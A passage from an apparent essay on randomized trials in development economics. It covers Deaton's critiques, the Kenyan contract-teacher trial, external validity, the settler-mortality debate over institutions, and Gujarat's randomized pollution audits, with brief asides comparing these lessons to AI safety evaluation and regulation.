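Before Kremer's trials, extra textbooks must have sounded at least as promising for Kenyan pupils as worm pills, and it would have been hard to predict how little they would do. Without a control group, a school with new textbooks and rising marks would have looked like a success.

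The trials also revealed very large differences in how much programmes achieve per dollar. *Should the WHO withdraw support for mass deworming?*, a defence of mass treatment, uses trial results to estimate that deworming adds 0.22 kg of body weight per dollar, more than 35 times as much as school meals. Schools have other reasons to feed children, so the ratio doesn't prove that they should stop. But even if the ratio were only five, a donor who only wants children to gain weight could do more by switching from school meals to deworming than by making school meals twice as efficient.

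### Deaton's objections and the replies

Deaton has used randomized trials himself and considers them useful, but he rejects the idea that they are a gold standard. He argues that funders who rank evidence by method will accept a small trial on the wrong population and ignore a large, careful study that wasn't randomized.

Ravallion adds that an unbiased method can give an estimate further from the truth than a biased one. Suppose a small trial is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of $5. A cheaper study of existing survey data overstates the effect by $2 on average, with a standard deviation of only $1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the cheaper study will come within $3 of the truth about 84% of the time and the trial about 45%.

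In practice, though, nobody knows how large the bias is, and it could be $20 instead of $2. Random assignment lets researchers calculate how large the chance errors are likely to be, which Deaton agrees is valuable. According to Ravallion, the econometrician Guido Imbens places randomized experiments at the top of the hierarchy of evidence, and even Lant Pritchett, a persistent critic of the trials, thinks they beat other ways of evaluating a programme. David McKenzie, another defender, responds to the complaint that trials have crowded out other work by noting that they make up only about 10% of papers in development economics.

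Extreme cases can also distort an average. Deaton recalls an American health insurance experiment in which one participant had an immensely expensive pregnancy. The result can then depend almost entirely on which group that person is assigned to. Hamory and colleagues dealt with this problem by dropping the top 1% of values, as they had planned in advance. Deaton argues that a real insurer has to pay for such a pregnancy, so dropping it may remove what matters most.

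Deaton's objection to averages applies even when a trial measures them perfectly. In the four villages, the average effect would still be $10 if households in one village gained $70 and those in the other three lost $10. He writes that a positive average implies only that at least one unit benefited, and most may have lost. Experimenters reply by breaking down their results. In the graduation trials, the gap in assets between the programme and control groups was more than ten times as large near the top of the distribution as near the bottom. But this compares the best-off households in one group with the best-off in the other. They may not be the households that gained most, and the comparison cannot show whether anyone lost. The deworming researchers could say which age group gained but could only guess why. It is hard to predict where else a programme will work without knowing why it helped.

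Deaton also criticizes the graduation study for reporting effects in standard deviations, which make unlike quantities look comparable. He would have preferred something like a rate of return. Banerjee and colleagues did publish costs, benefits and rates of return for each country, so his criticism holds for their headline numbers but not for the study as a whole.

Deaton's broadest complaint is political. He thinks many foundations and donors believe that "global poverty will yield to the right technical fixes" and treat ignoring politics as a virtue. He borrows an example from the economist Jean Drèze. A trial might show that Indian children who get eggs at school attend more often and are better nourished. Vegetarian groups would still oppose the eggs, poultry farmers would lobby for them, and some company would offer a powdered substitute. More trials won't settle that dispute. Banerjee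 and Duflo's answer in *Poor Economics*, as Deaton summarizes it, is that people only know what they are doing on small questions, so they must build knowledge trial by trial. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't address the political dispute over the eggs.

He also worries about consent, because some people don't know they are in an experiment, and those who do can hardly refuse freely when aid money is at stake. In the Kenyan deworming project, the charity couldn't treat every school at once, and the late schools eventually got the pills. This avoided one common ethical problem but didn't address consent.

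### The size of the enterprise

These objections haven't slowed the work. Ravallion cites a database with 333 published trials of programmes in developing countries for 2015 alone. Duflo directed J-PAL, a centre at MIT. Its *Anti-poverty strategy offers sustained benefit for world’s ultra-poor* (2015) reports that more than 202 million people had received programmes that the centre had evaluated and found effective.

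More recent figures come from two registries where economists record trials before running them. According to the Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), researchers registered just under 1,000 trials in 2019, about 1,650 in 2024, a similar number in 2025, and around 900 more by the middle of 2026. These totals cover all of economics, including trials in rich countries, and part of the rise may reflect stricter journal requirements. About one new trial in five now involves AI, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. Anthropic has committed $200 million to a research fund that will pay for large trials. Researchers plan for the average AI trial to take about eleven months, during which the leading developers release more than three generations of models.

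## The same programme in other places and other hands

The graduation programme's benefits far exceeded its costs in India but fell short of them in Honduras, although both countries tried much the same package. A government choosing a programme has to guess which result it will get, usually from trials that others ran elsewhere. In Kenya, researchers changed the organization running a programme while keeping almost everything else the same.

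### Contract teachers in Kenya

Schools hire contract teachers on short, renewable contracts, for much less than a civil servant's pay. By 2009 the evidence for the idea looked promising. *Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2013) cites a charity's trial in western Kenya, where pupils of contract teachers scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those of civil servants. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, an extra contract teacher had raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations in maths and 0.13 in language. Kenya's government was short of teachers and had frozen civil-service hiring, so it announced a national programme and agreed to a trial.

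*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) gives the full results. The researchers chose 192 crowded state primary schools across all eight provinces, sorted them into 64 groups of three similar schools and assigned the schools in each group by drawing coloured balls from bags. One school got a teacher through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, one got a teacher through the Ministry of Education, and one got no new teacher. Most of the new teachers earned $67 a month and a quarter earned $121, while the average civil-service teacher earned $261. In both cases the school employed the teacher, with the same contract and timetable. Teachers started in June 2010, and the researchers tested pupils in October 2011.

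Pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those in schools without a contract teacher. In the ministry's schools the gain was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These figures are adjusted for each school's 2009 scores. Without that adjustment the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, and chance could explain either. The ministry's schools happened to start 0.14 standard deviations ahead of the comparison schools and the charity's only 0.04 ahead, so much of the ministry's raw gain is a lead its pupils already had. Bold and colleagues looked for faults in the draw and the tests and found nothing serious, and adjusting for an unlucky draw is normal practice. Still, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 0.18 and 0.02 nearly one time in ten. Comparing each school with its own earlier scores gives a somewhat firmer gap of 0.20.

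### Why the ministry's teachers achieved less

The ministry filled its posts as often as the charity did, with about 87% of schools in each group finding a teacher, and the teachers went to the right classes about equally often. The ministry's recruits had more education than the charity's. Two-thirds of them were friends or relatives of existing staff or of the school's management committee, compared with 37% of the charity's. Pupils taught by these friends and relatives learned no less than other pupils did.

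The ministry was a worse employer, though. Its teachers waited an average of three months for their pay, while the charity's waited about two. Scores rose less where pay came later, and an extra month's delay was associated with a loss equal to about a third of the gap between the two groups. Supervisors visited 85% of the ministry's schools and 96% of the charity's. The ministry's teachers were in school during 63% of unannounced visits, compared with 73% for the charity's, but that difference could be due to chance.

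Politics probably did more damage. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry gave in to outside pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued, then organized protests and a strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent civil servants. The deal didn't cover the teachers in the trial. But when interviewers asked whether the union had represented their interests, 38% of the ministry's teachers said yes, compared with only 15% of the charity's.

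A short contract makes people work harder only if they believe they could lose the job for poor work. Teachers hired by the charity had reason to believe this. Those hired by the ministry had just watched it give permanent posts to thousands of people in similar jobs, and could reasonably expect the same. Bold and colleagues think this is why the two groups understood the same contract differently. The ministry's teachers turned out to be no more likely to get permanent posts. Soon after the trial, 42% of them had one, compared with 47% of the charity's teachers.

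Some of the test results fit this explanation. Pupils gained 0.29 standard deviations less where a ministry teacher had been in contact with the union, and 0.26 less where one of the 18,000 worked at the same school. The charity's schools showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap to the backlash. However, union visits were not random, and only 111 teachers gave interviews.

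Whether teachers felt represented by the union accounts for less than a third of the gap, although the researchers say it accounts for the gap almost exactly. Pupils whose teachers felt represented gained 0.21 less than other pupils, but that would explain the whole gap only if all the ministry's teachers felt represented and none of the charity's did. The share who felt represented differed by 23 percentage points, which accounts for about 0.05.

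The trial also tested different versions of the programme, and some worked when the ministry ran them. Pupils gained 0.53 standard deviations where the ministry chose the teacher centrally, paid the higher salary and trained the school's committee of parents and staff to supervise. Only four schools tried that combination, so the figure could be far off. The national programme left out the training, so it most resembled a version in which the ministry's pupils did no better than pupils with no contract teacher.

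In their 2013 paper, Bold and colleagues found no sign that the location of the earlier trials had made their results misleading. The programme worked across very different parts of Kenya when the charity ran it, but failed in the same provinces under the ministry. The effect of a contract teacher therefore depends on which organization runs the programme, and on what the programme's staff believe that organization will do.

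The same caution applies to AI safety methods. OpenAI and Apollo Research got their results on deception with a method they had designed themselves and wanted to understand. A company that adopted it only to satisfy a regulator might train and test less carefully. Laboratory experiments can examine whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations, but that is a separate problem.

### How well one study predicts another

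In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2019), the economist Eva Vivalt measured external validity using a database of 635 studies of 20 kinds of programme. About three-quarters of the studies were randomized trials. She treats each result as the sum of the average effect of that kind of programme, a real local departure from that average, and sampling error. The larger the local departures are compared with the average, the less we can infer from a study in one place about the programme's effect in another.

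Suppose a kind of tutoring raises scores by 0.1 standard deviations on average, and its true effects in different places follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then it lowers scores in about 31% of places, and someone who knows the average exactly and predicts a gain everywhere will be wrong in those places.

Vivalt's real figures are close to that. For the median combination of programme and outcome, she calculated a 67% chance of correctly predicting whether a similar study would find a gain or a loss, compared with 50% by chance. The typical error in predicting the size of the effect was 2.15 times the average effect. Collins's *Generalisability* gives slightly worse figures, 61% and about 2.5 times, for the article Vivalt published the following year.

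Some programmes were much more predictable than others. The chance of correctly predicting the direction of an effect was at least 90% for bed nets on malaria, conditional cash grants on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. It was barely above 50% for most effects of small loans and financial education.

How much of this variation is real depends on the programme and the method. Vivalt attributed only 9% of it to sampling error, so larger samples wouldn't have made the results agree. But VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* reports that sampling error made up about 60% of the variation in trials of small loans, and concludes that those trials were reasonably good guides to one another. Predicting the direction of an effect is also a harsh test when the average is close to zero, because small local differences can then turn a gain into a loss.

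The Kenyan pattern also appears in the database. Vivalt (2020), the published version, finds that government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after controlling for study size.

Weak organizations are one possible reason that programmes seem to work less well in government hands. Another is that some may never have worked as well as academic journals suggested. Collins describes Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos's comparison of trials of "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter. In journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the letter asked by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In trials run by two American units that specialize in nudges for government, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, since journals prefer striking results. Selective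 publication can't explain the gap in Kenya, where the same study covered both the charity's schools and the ministry's.

### When poor local data beat good foreign data

If effects vary this much, a government might do better with flawed data of its own than with excellent trials from abroad. For example, a farming programme might run in three countries. A perfect trial in each country would find the true gain in monthly income there. An ordinary survey, which compares farmers who joined with farmers who didn't, would overstate the gain because ambitious farmers are more likely to join.

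| Country | True gain | Average of the other two countries' trials | Local survey | Local survey minus the other two countries' average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | $28 | $10 | $4 |
| B | $20 | $20 | $24 | $17 |
| C | $36 | $12 | $44 | $39 |
| Average miss | | $16 | $6 | $2 |

The surveys come much closer than the trials, even though every survey is biased and every trial is perfect, because the programme's effect varies more between countries than the surveys' bias does. If the true gains were $18, $20 and $22, the foreign trials would miss by only $2 on average, and the surveys, with the same bias as before, would still miss by $6. The last column instead uses the foreign trials to estimate how much surveys tend to exaggerate.

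Lant Pritchett, a development economist who used to work at the World Bank, made this comparison with real data in *“Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence” is Bad Advice* (Pritchett, 2023). For 42 countries, he estimated how many times more a worker with little schooling would earn in the United States than at home. The estimates averaged 4.87 but ranged from 1.7 for Morocco to 16.4 for Yemen. Using the overall average as the prediction for every country gave a typical error of 3.26. Using each country's own survey data, adjusted only for recorded differences such as age and education, gave a typical error of 1.70. Subtracting the average bias reduced that to 1.48.

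The squared error of the local data is the square of their average bias plus the square of the bias's spread, here 0.84² + 1.48², or 1.70². Local data have the smaller error whenever that sum is less than the squared spread of the true effects. They did so again with 29 country estimates of how much more children learn in private schools, with an error of 0.18 against 0.24, but did slightly worse than the alternative once Pritchett dropped Morocco.

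His comparison favours the local data. He had no trials for most of these countries, so he calculated each "true" effect from the same surveys, assuming that unrecorded differences between people bias the results about as much as recorded ones do. This meant comparing the surveys with corrected versions of themselves, which makes them look accurate. The one test against real trials, of small loans in six countries, gave mixed results. Local data always predicted business profits better. For household spending, they predicted better when only a few trials were available, but the average of all the trials did slightly better. Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, likewise find that the advantage of local data shrinks as more places repeat an experiment, though it may not disappear.

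Pritchett's logical point doesn't depend on who is right. New Zealand gave work visas to Tongans by lottery, and the winners earned 3.63 times what they would have earned at home. An ordinary comparison gave 4.83, which was too high by 1.2. For Guatemalans moving to the United States, an ordinary comparison gives 3.2. Someone relying on the excellent Tongan trial could raise that to 3.63 by assuming that the effect carries over, or lower it to 2.0 by assuming that the bias does.

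### Programmes that travelled

Trials can still be useful, and Pritchett names a dozen or so that changed his mind. He objects to treating them as rigorous evidence of anything beyond "what happened when they did exactly what they did". But some programmes do succeed when someone else runs them. Bold and colleagues cite Kenya's national deworming campaign, which the government ran successfully after Miguel and Kremer's trial. Who runs a programme matters less for a pill than for a contract, because a contract depends on a promise about the future.

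Teaching at the right level, which groups pupils by what they can already do instead of by age, is a well-known programme that spread to other places after people adapted it. In an early Indian version, a charity hired young women to tutor pupils who had fallen behind, and scores rose by 0.28 standard deviations. Later trials in India tested what extra support would let governments run the method too. According to Pritchett, the gains still differ about tenfold between studies. He adds in *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend* that the method spread for more complicated reasons than trials persuading people, and says he was involved in its spread.

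Defenders of trials can also say that only a trial revealed the Kenyan failure. Without the charity's schools for comparison, the ministry's results would have looked like proof that contract teachers don't work. The World Bank's *Contract teachers in Kenya*, an early commentary, rejects the conclusions that trials are a waste of time and that charities should run everything. It recommends more trials with governments, since only they can reach most pupils. Government schools had about 90% of Kenya's primary enrolment.

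Such trials can help a government only if it waits for the results. Kenya's government hired its 18,000 teachers a year before the researchers tested the pupils, and it left out the training that seems to have made the programme work.

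## Comparisons across countries and centuries

In Kenya, the same teaching contract worked for a charity but failed for a ministry. Economists who study institutions look for such differences between whole countries, asking why some governments enforce contracts and leave private property alone while others don't, and how much richer people become as a result. Since they can't randomly assign governments to countries, they compare existing ones and search the past for events that changed the rules by accident.

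A few cases come close to an experiment. North and South Korea had a common culture before they came under opposite economic systems, and the South is now far richer. But divided countries are rare, and they can't show how much of the gap between, say, Nigeria and Chile comes from institutions. Comparing all countries at once doesn't settle the question either, because rich countries can afford better courts. A third factor, such as climate, might also affect both courts and incomes, and the analysts who grade institutions may give rich countries better marks because they are rich.

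### Settler deaths as a substitute for a lottery

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) proposed a way round these problems. It argued that Europeans set up different kinds of colony depending on whether they could survive there. Where settlers stayed healthy, they came in large numbers and demanded the rights they had known at home. Where most of them died, the colonial power built what the paper calls an extractive state, whose main purpose was to move wealth to Europe.

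A British committee considered sending convicts to an island up the Gambia River but concluded that the death rate there would be too high even for convicts. The government eventually sent them to Australia. Settlers there then pressed for jury trials, protection from arbitrary arrest and elected representatives, and Britain gave way. In the Belgian Congo, by contrast, taxes on Africans approached 60% of their income in the 1920s and 1930s.

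These arrangements often outlasted colonial rule. A small group that inherits an extractive state can keep what the state extracts, but it would have to pay for courts that limit its own power. Mobutu, for example, brought forced labour back to the Congo after independence. On this account, disease kept settlers away, their absence led to extractive rules, and those rules keep people poor today.

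Economists call settler mortality, used in this way, an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects the supposed cause (here, institutions) and can affect the outcome (income) only through that cause.

Acemoglu and colleagues had data for 64 former colonies. They measured institutions with an index, from 0 to 10, of how safe investors' property is from government seizure. They measured settler mortality by the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries.

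Where the death rate was twice as high, the index of institutions is about 0.42 points lower today and income is about a third lower. If death rates affect income only through institutions, the 0.42-point difference must account for the whole income gap, and one can scale up from there to larger differences. Nigeria scored 5.6 on the index and Chile 7.8, so improving Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could raise its income as much as sevenfold in the long run. Chile was more than eleven times as rich as Nigeria. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, a working paper that preceded the article, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000) estimated that institutions explain about three-quarters of the income differences between former colonies.

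The effect is almost twice as large as the one they got by simply comparing institutions with income, which is odd because a simple comparison should overstate the effect. They attribute the difference to the index, which captures only part of what matters about a country's institutions. Noise in a measure makes its link with income look weaker than it is.

### Other routes from mortality to income

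The calculation fails if settler mortality affects today's income by some other route. Most obviously, malaria might still be making people in the same places poor. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that malaria and yellow fever killed mainly newcomers. British troops in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 70 to 170 per thousand a year, while local troops there died at 11 and 13, slightly below the rate for British troops at home. When the researchers adjusted for malaria today, the estimated effect of institutions fell by about a quarter but remained clear. They also replaced mortality with a record of where yellow fever had once occurred, a useful check because that disease has mostly disappeared, and got nearly the original effect. But among African countries alone, the link between mortality and their main measure of institutions was much weaker, and the effect on income was no longer statistically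 significant.

A harder objection, made by Edward Glaeser and three colleagues in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), is that settlers may have brought mainly human capital, meaning education and skills. If settlers founded schools as well as courts, low mortality would have raised incomes through both, and the calculation would attribute the schools' effect to the courts. If schooling accounted for half of the effect of mortality on income, the predicted gain for Nigeria would shrink from sevenfold to less than threefold.

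Acemoglu and colleagues have a partial answer. Their result holds when they leave out the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and when they adjust for the share of the population with European ancestors. But settlers' schools may also have taught people who had no European ancestors. Adjusting for schooling would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure, because good institutions give people a reason to get an education. With only one instrument, they cannot separate the effect of institutions from that of schooling.

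### Albouy's critique and the reply

Mortality must also be a reliable guide to institutions, and the economist David Albouy doubts that the death rates are good enough to show this. In a comment that shares the original paper's title, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Albouy (2012) points out that only 28 of the 64 countries have a rate from within their own borders. The original authors gave the other 36 a rate from somewhere they judged to have similar diseases.

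Some of the choices of mortality data look strange. The rates for Mali and six other countries, including Angola and Uganda, come from French campaigns in western Mali. The rates for 16 Latin American countries are based on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the losses of French soldiers in Mexico. Hong Kong's rate of 14.9 per thousand is that of a British force fighting 1,200 miles away near Beijing, while soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s died at a rate of 285 per thousand.

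Albouy's second complaint is potentially more damaging, because it concerns errors that all bias the results in the same direction. Soldiers on campaign drink dirty water and sleep rough, so they die of disease more often than soldiers in barracks. The data use campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor and have weak property rights. Tunisia, for instance, has a campaign rate of 63, while nearby Malta has a rate of 16.3. If researchers take wartime figures for poor countries and peacetime figures for rich ones, high mortality will seem to go with poverty even if settlers would have faced the same risk in both.

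When Albouy drops the 36 borrowed rates, the basic link between mortality and institutions stays about the same size but becomes less certain, and it weakens noticeably once he adjusts for geography. When he also adjusts for whether a rate comes from a campaign or from African labourers, the link weakens by more than 40% and chance could explain what remains. The last step of the calculation then becomes unreliable, because it divides the income difference by a difference in institutions that may be zero, which can give an answer of almost any size.

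Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) reply to Albouy in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. They object to discarding more than half their sample, cite military and life-insurance records that support many of the borrowed rates, and say that he misclassified at least ten campaigns. They also trace much of his result to Gambia, which has a fairly good score for institutions but a recorded death rate of 1,470 per thousand. (A rate can exceed 1,000 because the army replaced soldiers who died.) If they drop Gambia or cap every death rate at 250 per thousand, the link between death rates and institutions reappears even among the countries with rates of their own.

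The cap is sensible in principle, because a settler who expects a one-in-four chance of dying within a year will probably stay at home, and a higher risk can't deter him much further. But Acemoglu and colleagues introduced it partly in response to an early draft of Albouy's criticism. Albouy calls it ad hoc and says it removes much of the variation within Africa while giving more weight to doubtful contrasts elsewhere, such as the one between Argentina and the United States. If one country can decide the result, the 28-country sample is too small to support either side firmly.

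### What experts made of the dispute

More than a decade later, Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026) surveyed other researchers about the exchange in *Seeking Scientific Consensus*. They invited 3,022 scholars, most of whom had cited one of the papers, and recruited a few more through professional mailing lists. In total, 352 took part. After reading neutral summaries, participants placed themselves on a scale from full agreement with the original authors to full agreement with Albouy. About 38% leaned towards the original authors, 51% towards Albouy and 11% towards neither. The answers were spread across the whole scale, so the small majority for Albouy does not show a consensus.

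Agreement that institutions matter for development was nevertheless very high. Participants agreed much less about the specific link from settler mortality to institutions. Many must therefore have other reasons for believing that institutions matter, such as evidence from the divided countries or their own reading of history.

Only about one in ten of the invited scholars replied, and critics of the original paper may have been keener to take part. The survey took place in spring 2024, before the Nobel prize that October. A speech at the award ceremony credited the laureates with "solid evidence for a causal effect" of institutions, but Buchner and colleagues found no such agreement among the experts they asked. They think the dispute persists because it is about how to reconstruct old death rates, and no independent record can show who did it correctly.

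### Growth and poverty

Lant Pritchett, who defended local data against foreign trials, supports the case for large-scale change with more recent figures. By "national development" he means a more productive economy, a more responsive government, more capable public agencies and more equal treatment of citizens. *Randomizing Development* (Pritchett, 2019) uses 389 national household consumption surveys to compare poverty rates with median consumption, the level that half the population falls below. Pritchett fitted a flexible curve for each of three poverty lines, and each time median consumption accounted for more than 98% of the variation in poverty. He concludes that anti-poverty programmes can explain at most about 1% of that variation.

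That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the median and the poverty rate both describe the same distribution of consumption and are bound to move together. If the median household is exactly at the poverty line, half the population is poor by definition. Twelve hypothetical countries can illustrate how strong this link is. In each, consumption follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and inequality is low, medium or high, with a Gini coefficient of 0.28, 0.38 or 0.48, where 0 means that everyone consumes the same amount.

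| Inequality | Median half the poverty line | Median at the line | Median twice the line | Median four times the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% poor | 50% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Middling | 84% poor | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| High | 78% poor | 50% | 22% | 6% |

In this table, too, the median accounts for 98% of the variation in poverty, though the countries are hypothetical and have no history, government or anti-poverty programme. Yet where the median is twice the poverty line, the most unequal country has almost three times as many poor people as the most equal one. A government that reduced poverty from 22% to 8% would achieve a great deal, but the reduction would hardly affect Pritchett's percentage.

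Pritchett acknowledges in a footnote that both numbers summarize the same distribution, but replies that the close fit isn't inevitable, since programmes could in theory make the poor better off without changing the median. That is true, but in the poorest countries the median household is also poor. A programme that reached most poor families there would raise the median, and his method would count its success as growth.

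His comparison of effect sizes is more useful. In a typical country from the poorest quarter, 72% of people live on less than $1.90 a day. If that rate were one standard deviation lower than average for the country's median consumption, it would be 69%. If median consumption had grown two percentage points a year faster for twenty years, the rate would be 36%. An extra 0.2 points a year would have brought it down to 68%. The 69% figure is based on how much countries differ now, so it may understate what a large, well-run programme could do. Still, no programme in the trials described earlier came close to halving a country's poverty.

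Pritchett also ran a test that avoids most of the arithmetic problem. The Social Progress Index combines 53 measures of outcomes such as health, schooling and safety, and leaves out national income. Across 140 countries, income per person, a democracy score and a rating of government effectiveness together accounted for about 93% of the variation in the index. Some overlap remains because both the index and the democracy score count political rights. The correlation also doesn't show which came first, since healthy and educated people may also build better governments.

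Neither result isolates the effect of rules. The poverty figures show what happens when typical households consume more. The settler study was meant to test whether better institutions cause that growth.

### Cheap cures and national health budgets

If programmes work in trials, countries that spend more on them should have better results. In the 1990s Pritchett and Deon Filmer looked for this pattern in child mortality. Studies at the time suggested that vaccines, or simple treatments for dehydration, could save a life for between $100 and $1,000. But in national data, the effect of public health spending on child deaths was hard to distinguish from zero, and the best estimate implied a cost of millions of dollars per life saved. Pritchett calls this discrepancy the micro-macro paradox.

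Both figures can be right. Suppose a health ministry spends $1 billion a year, including $1 million on vaccines that save 1,000 children at $1,000 per life. If the rest of the budget saves nobody, the ministry has spent an average of $1 million per life, even though the vaccines worked as promised. Some public care may even do harm. Pritchett cites later studies of Indian public clinics and says their outpatient treatment did not even meet the standard of doing no harm.

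However, the national figures are weak evidence that spending achieves nothing. Income, inequality, women's schooling, region and whether a country is Muslim already accounted for 95% of the differences in child mortality. Errors in measuring child deaths could account for most or all of the rest, so a benefit from spending would have been hard to detect. Governments may also spend more where children are sicker, which would make their spending look less effective than it is.

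Pritchett and Filmer found a similar pattern in schools, where the learning gained per dollar varied by up to a thousandfold depending on what the money bought. Higher wages and smaller classes, which teachers like, generally achieved far less per dollar than desks and learning materials, although Kremer's extra textbooks in Kenya did almost nothing. J-PAL, the centre Duflo directed, later published a ranking with equally large differences and recommended the cost-effective options. Pritchett asked who that recommendation was for. A ministry that spends its budget on wages because teachers are politically powerful won't change course just because researchers publish a ranking. AI safety methods could face the same difficulty if, as Nielsen argues, companies mostly pay for the safety that customers notice.

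### From a cause to a reform

Even if the settler study is entirely right, it gives a reformer little to act on. Nobody can change how many soldiers died in 1820, and Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that they had treated institutions largely as a "black box" and that their results don't identify the concrete steps that would improve them. Their index measures how likely a government is to seize property, which is a result of its rules and politics rather than a rule itself. A country might score well because its courts can stop the president, or because the current president has decided to leave investors alone.

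"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" says that history does not fix a country's future, and gives Japan after 1868 and South Korea in the 1960s as examples of countries that gained from better institutions. But South Korea's leader for most of that decade had first taken power in a military coup. A government that wanted to copy his success would have to guess whether investors needed limits on the ruler's power or only a ruler who wanted growth.

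Nobody could repeat this kind of study on frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and no accident of history gave them different rules. The evidence from countries is good reason to think the rules governing AI companies could matter enormously. But a legislature can't learn from it whether to make developers pay for harm or to require inspections of their models before release, or how to pass either law over the companies' objections.

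## Trials that changed the rules: pollution auditors in India and audit proposals for AI

A government can sometimes assign a small rule by lottery, though nobody can assign constitutions to countries that way. In 2009 the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, let researchers randomly assign the rule on who chooses and pays the auditors of factories. One of the researchers was Esther Duflo, who this time was testing an institution instead of a single programme.

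### Auditors who worked for the factories

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court, believing that government inspections were failing, set up a system of private audits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, was supposed to sample the waste water and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

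*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that looked strict. Each audit team needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

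Yet plants paid only about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly $800. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. Plants could shop for a lenient auditor, so auditors who wanted more work had reason to become known as lenient. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and did little more than formally review them.

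### What the new rules did

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Researchers randomly chose about half of the plants to be audited under different rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

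Near the end of the trial, the engineers also visited some plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could see what the auditors there had been hiding. For dust and soot in chimney gas, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as only just within it. The engineers found 59% above the limit.

Across all pollutants, about 44 of every 100 readings at these plants were above the limit, but auditors reported only about 16. Under the new rules, about 38 were above it, and auditors reported 33. Duflo and colleagues calculate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when the plant hadn't hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come only from the lottery selecting better auditors.

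About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower where the new rules had applied. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. This is the problem of extreme cases that Deaton raised about trials, but these plants had long records of violations and are the ones a regulator most wants to find.

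The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cleaned up, while those slightly above the limit mostly didn't, probably because of how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. An honest report therefore improved a plant's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to respond with a severe penalty.

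Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own, because the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers hadn't assigned the bonus separately, and something else could have changed at the same time.

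The parts also depend on one another. Without random assignment, a plant could still choose an auditor known to be lenient, even if a central pool paid the fee. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor would have reason to invent readings. Without the surprise visits, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the flat fee. A government that adopted only the cheapest part might therefore get none of the benefit. Kenya's ministry similarly left out the training that seems to have made contract teachers effective.

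The researchers tentatively estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. The regulator later adopted the main ideas. Its revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecking by academic auditors, according to 3ie, which helped pay for the trial. Adoption was easier because the regulator had taken part from the start, and plants and auditors already agreed the old system wasn't working. However, Gujarat also had good rules on paper in 1996, so the adoption of the scheme doesn't show that auditors remained honest after the researchers left.

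### Institutions in form only

Another trial shows how little a reform can change. After Sierra Leone's civil war, a programme called GoBifo tried to make village government more democratic. Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel, one of the deworming researchers, describe it in *Reshaping Institutions* (2012). A lottery divided 236 villages into two equal groups. Each village in one group received a grant of roughly $5,000 and months of help from outside organizers, on condition that women and young people helped decide how to spend the money.

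The villages with grants got better local facilities and did somewhat better economically. To find out whether they also governed themselves differently, the researchers later offered every village new opportunities, including vouchers for building materials that a village could use only if it raised some money of its own. Villages that had been through the programme were no better at raising the money than the others, and women played no larger part in decisions. But a follow-up eleven years after the programme began found modest improvements in village institutions.

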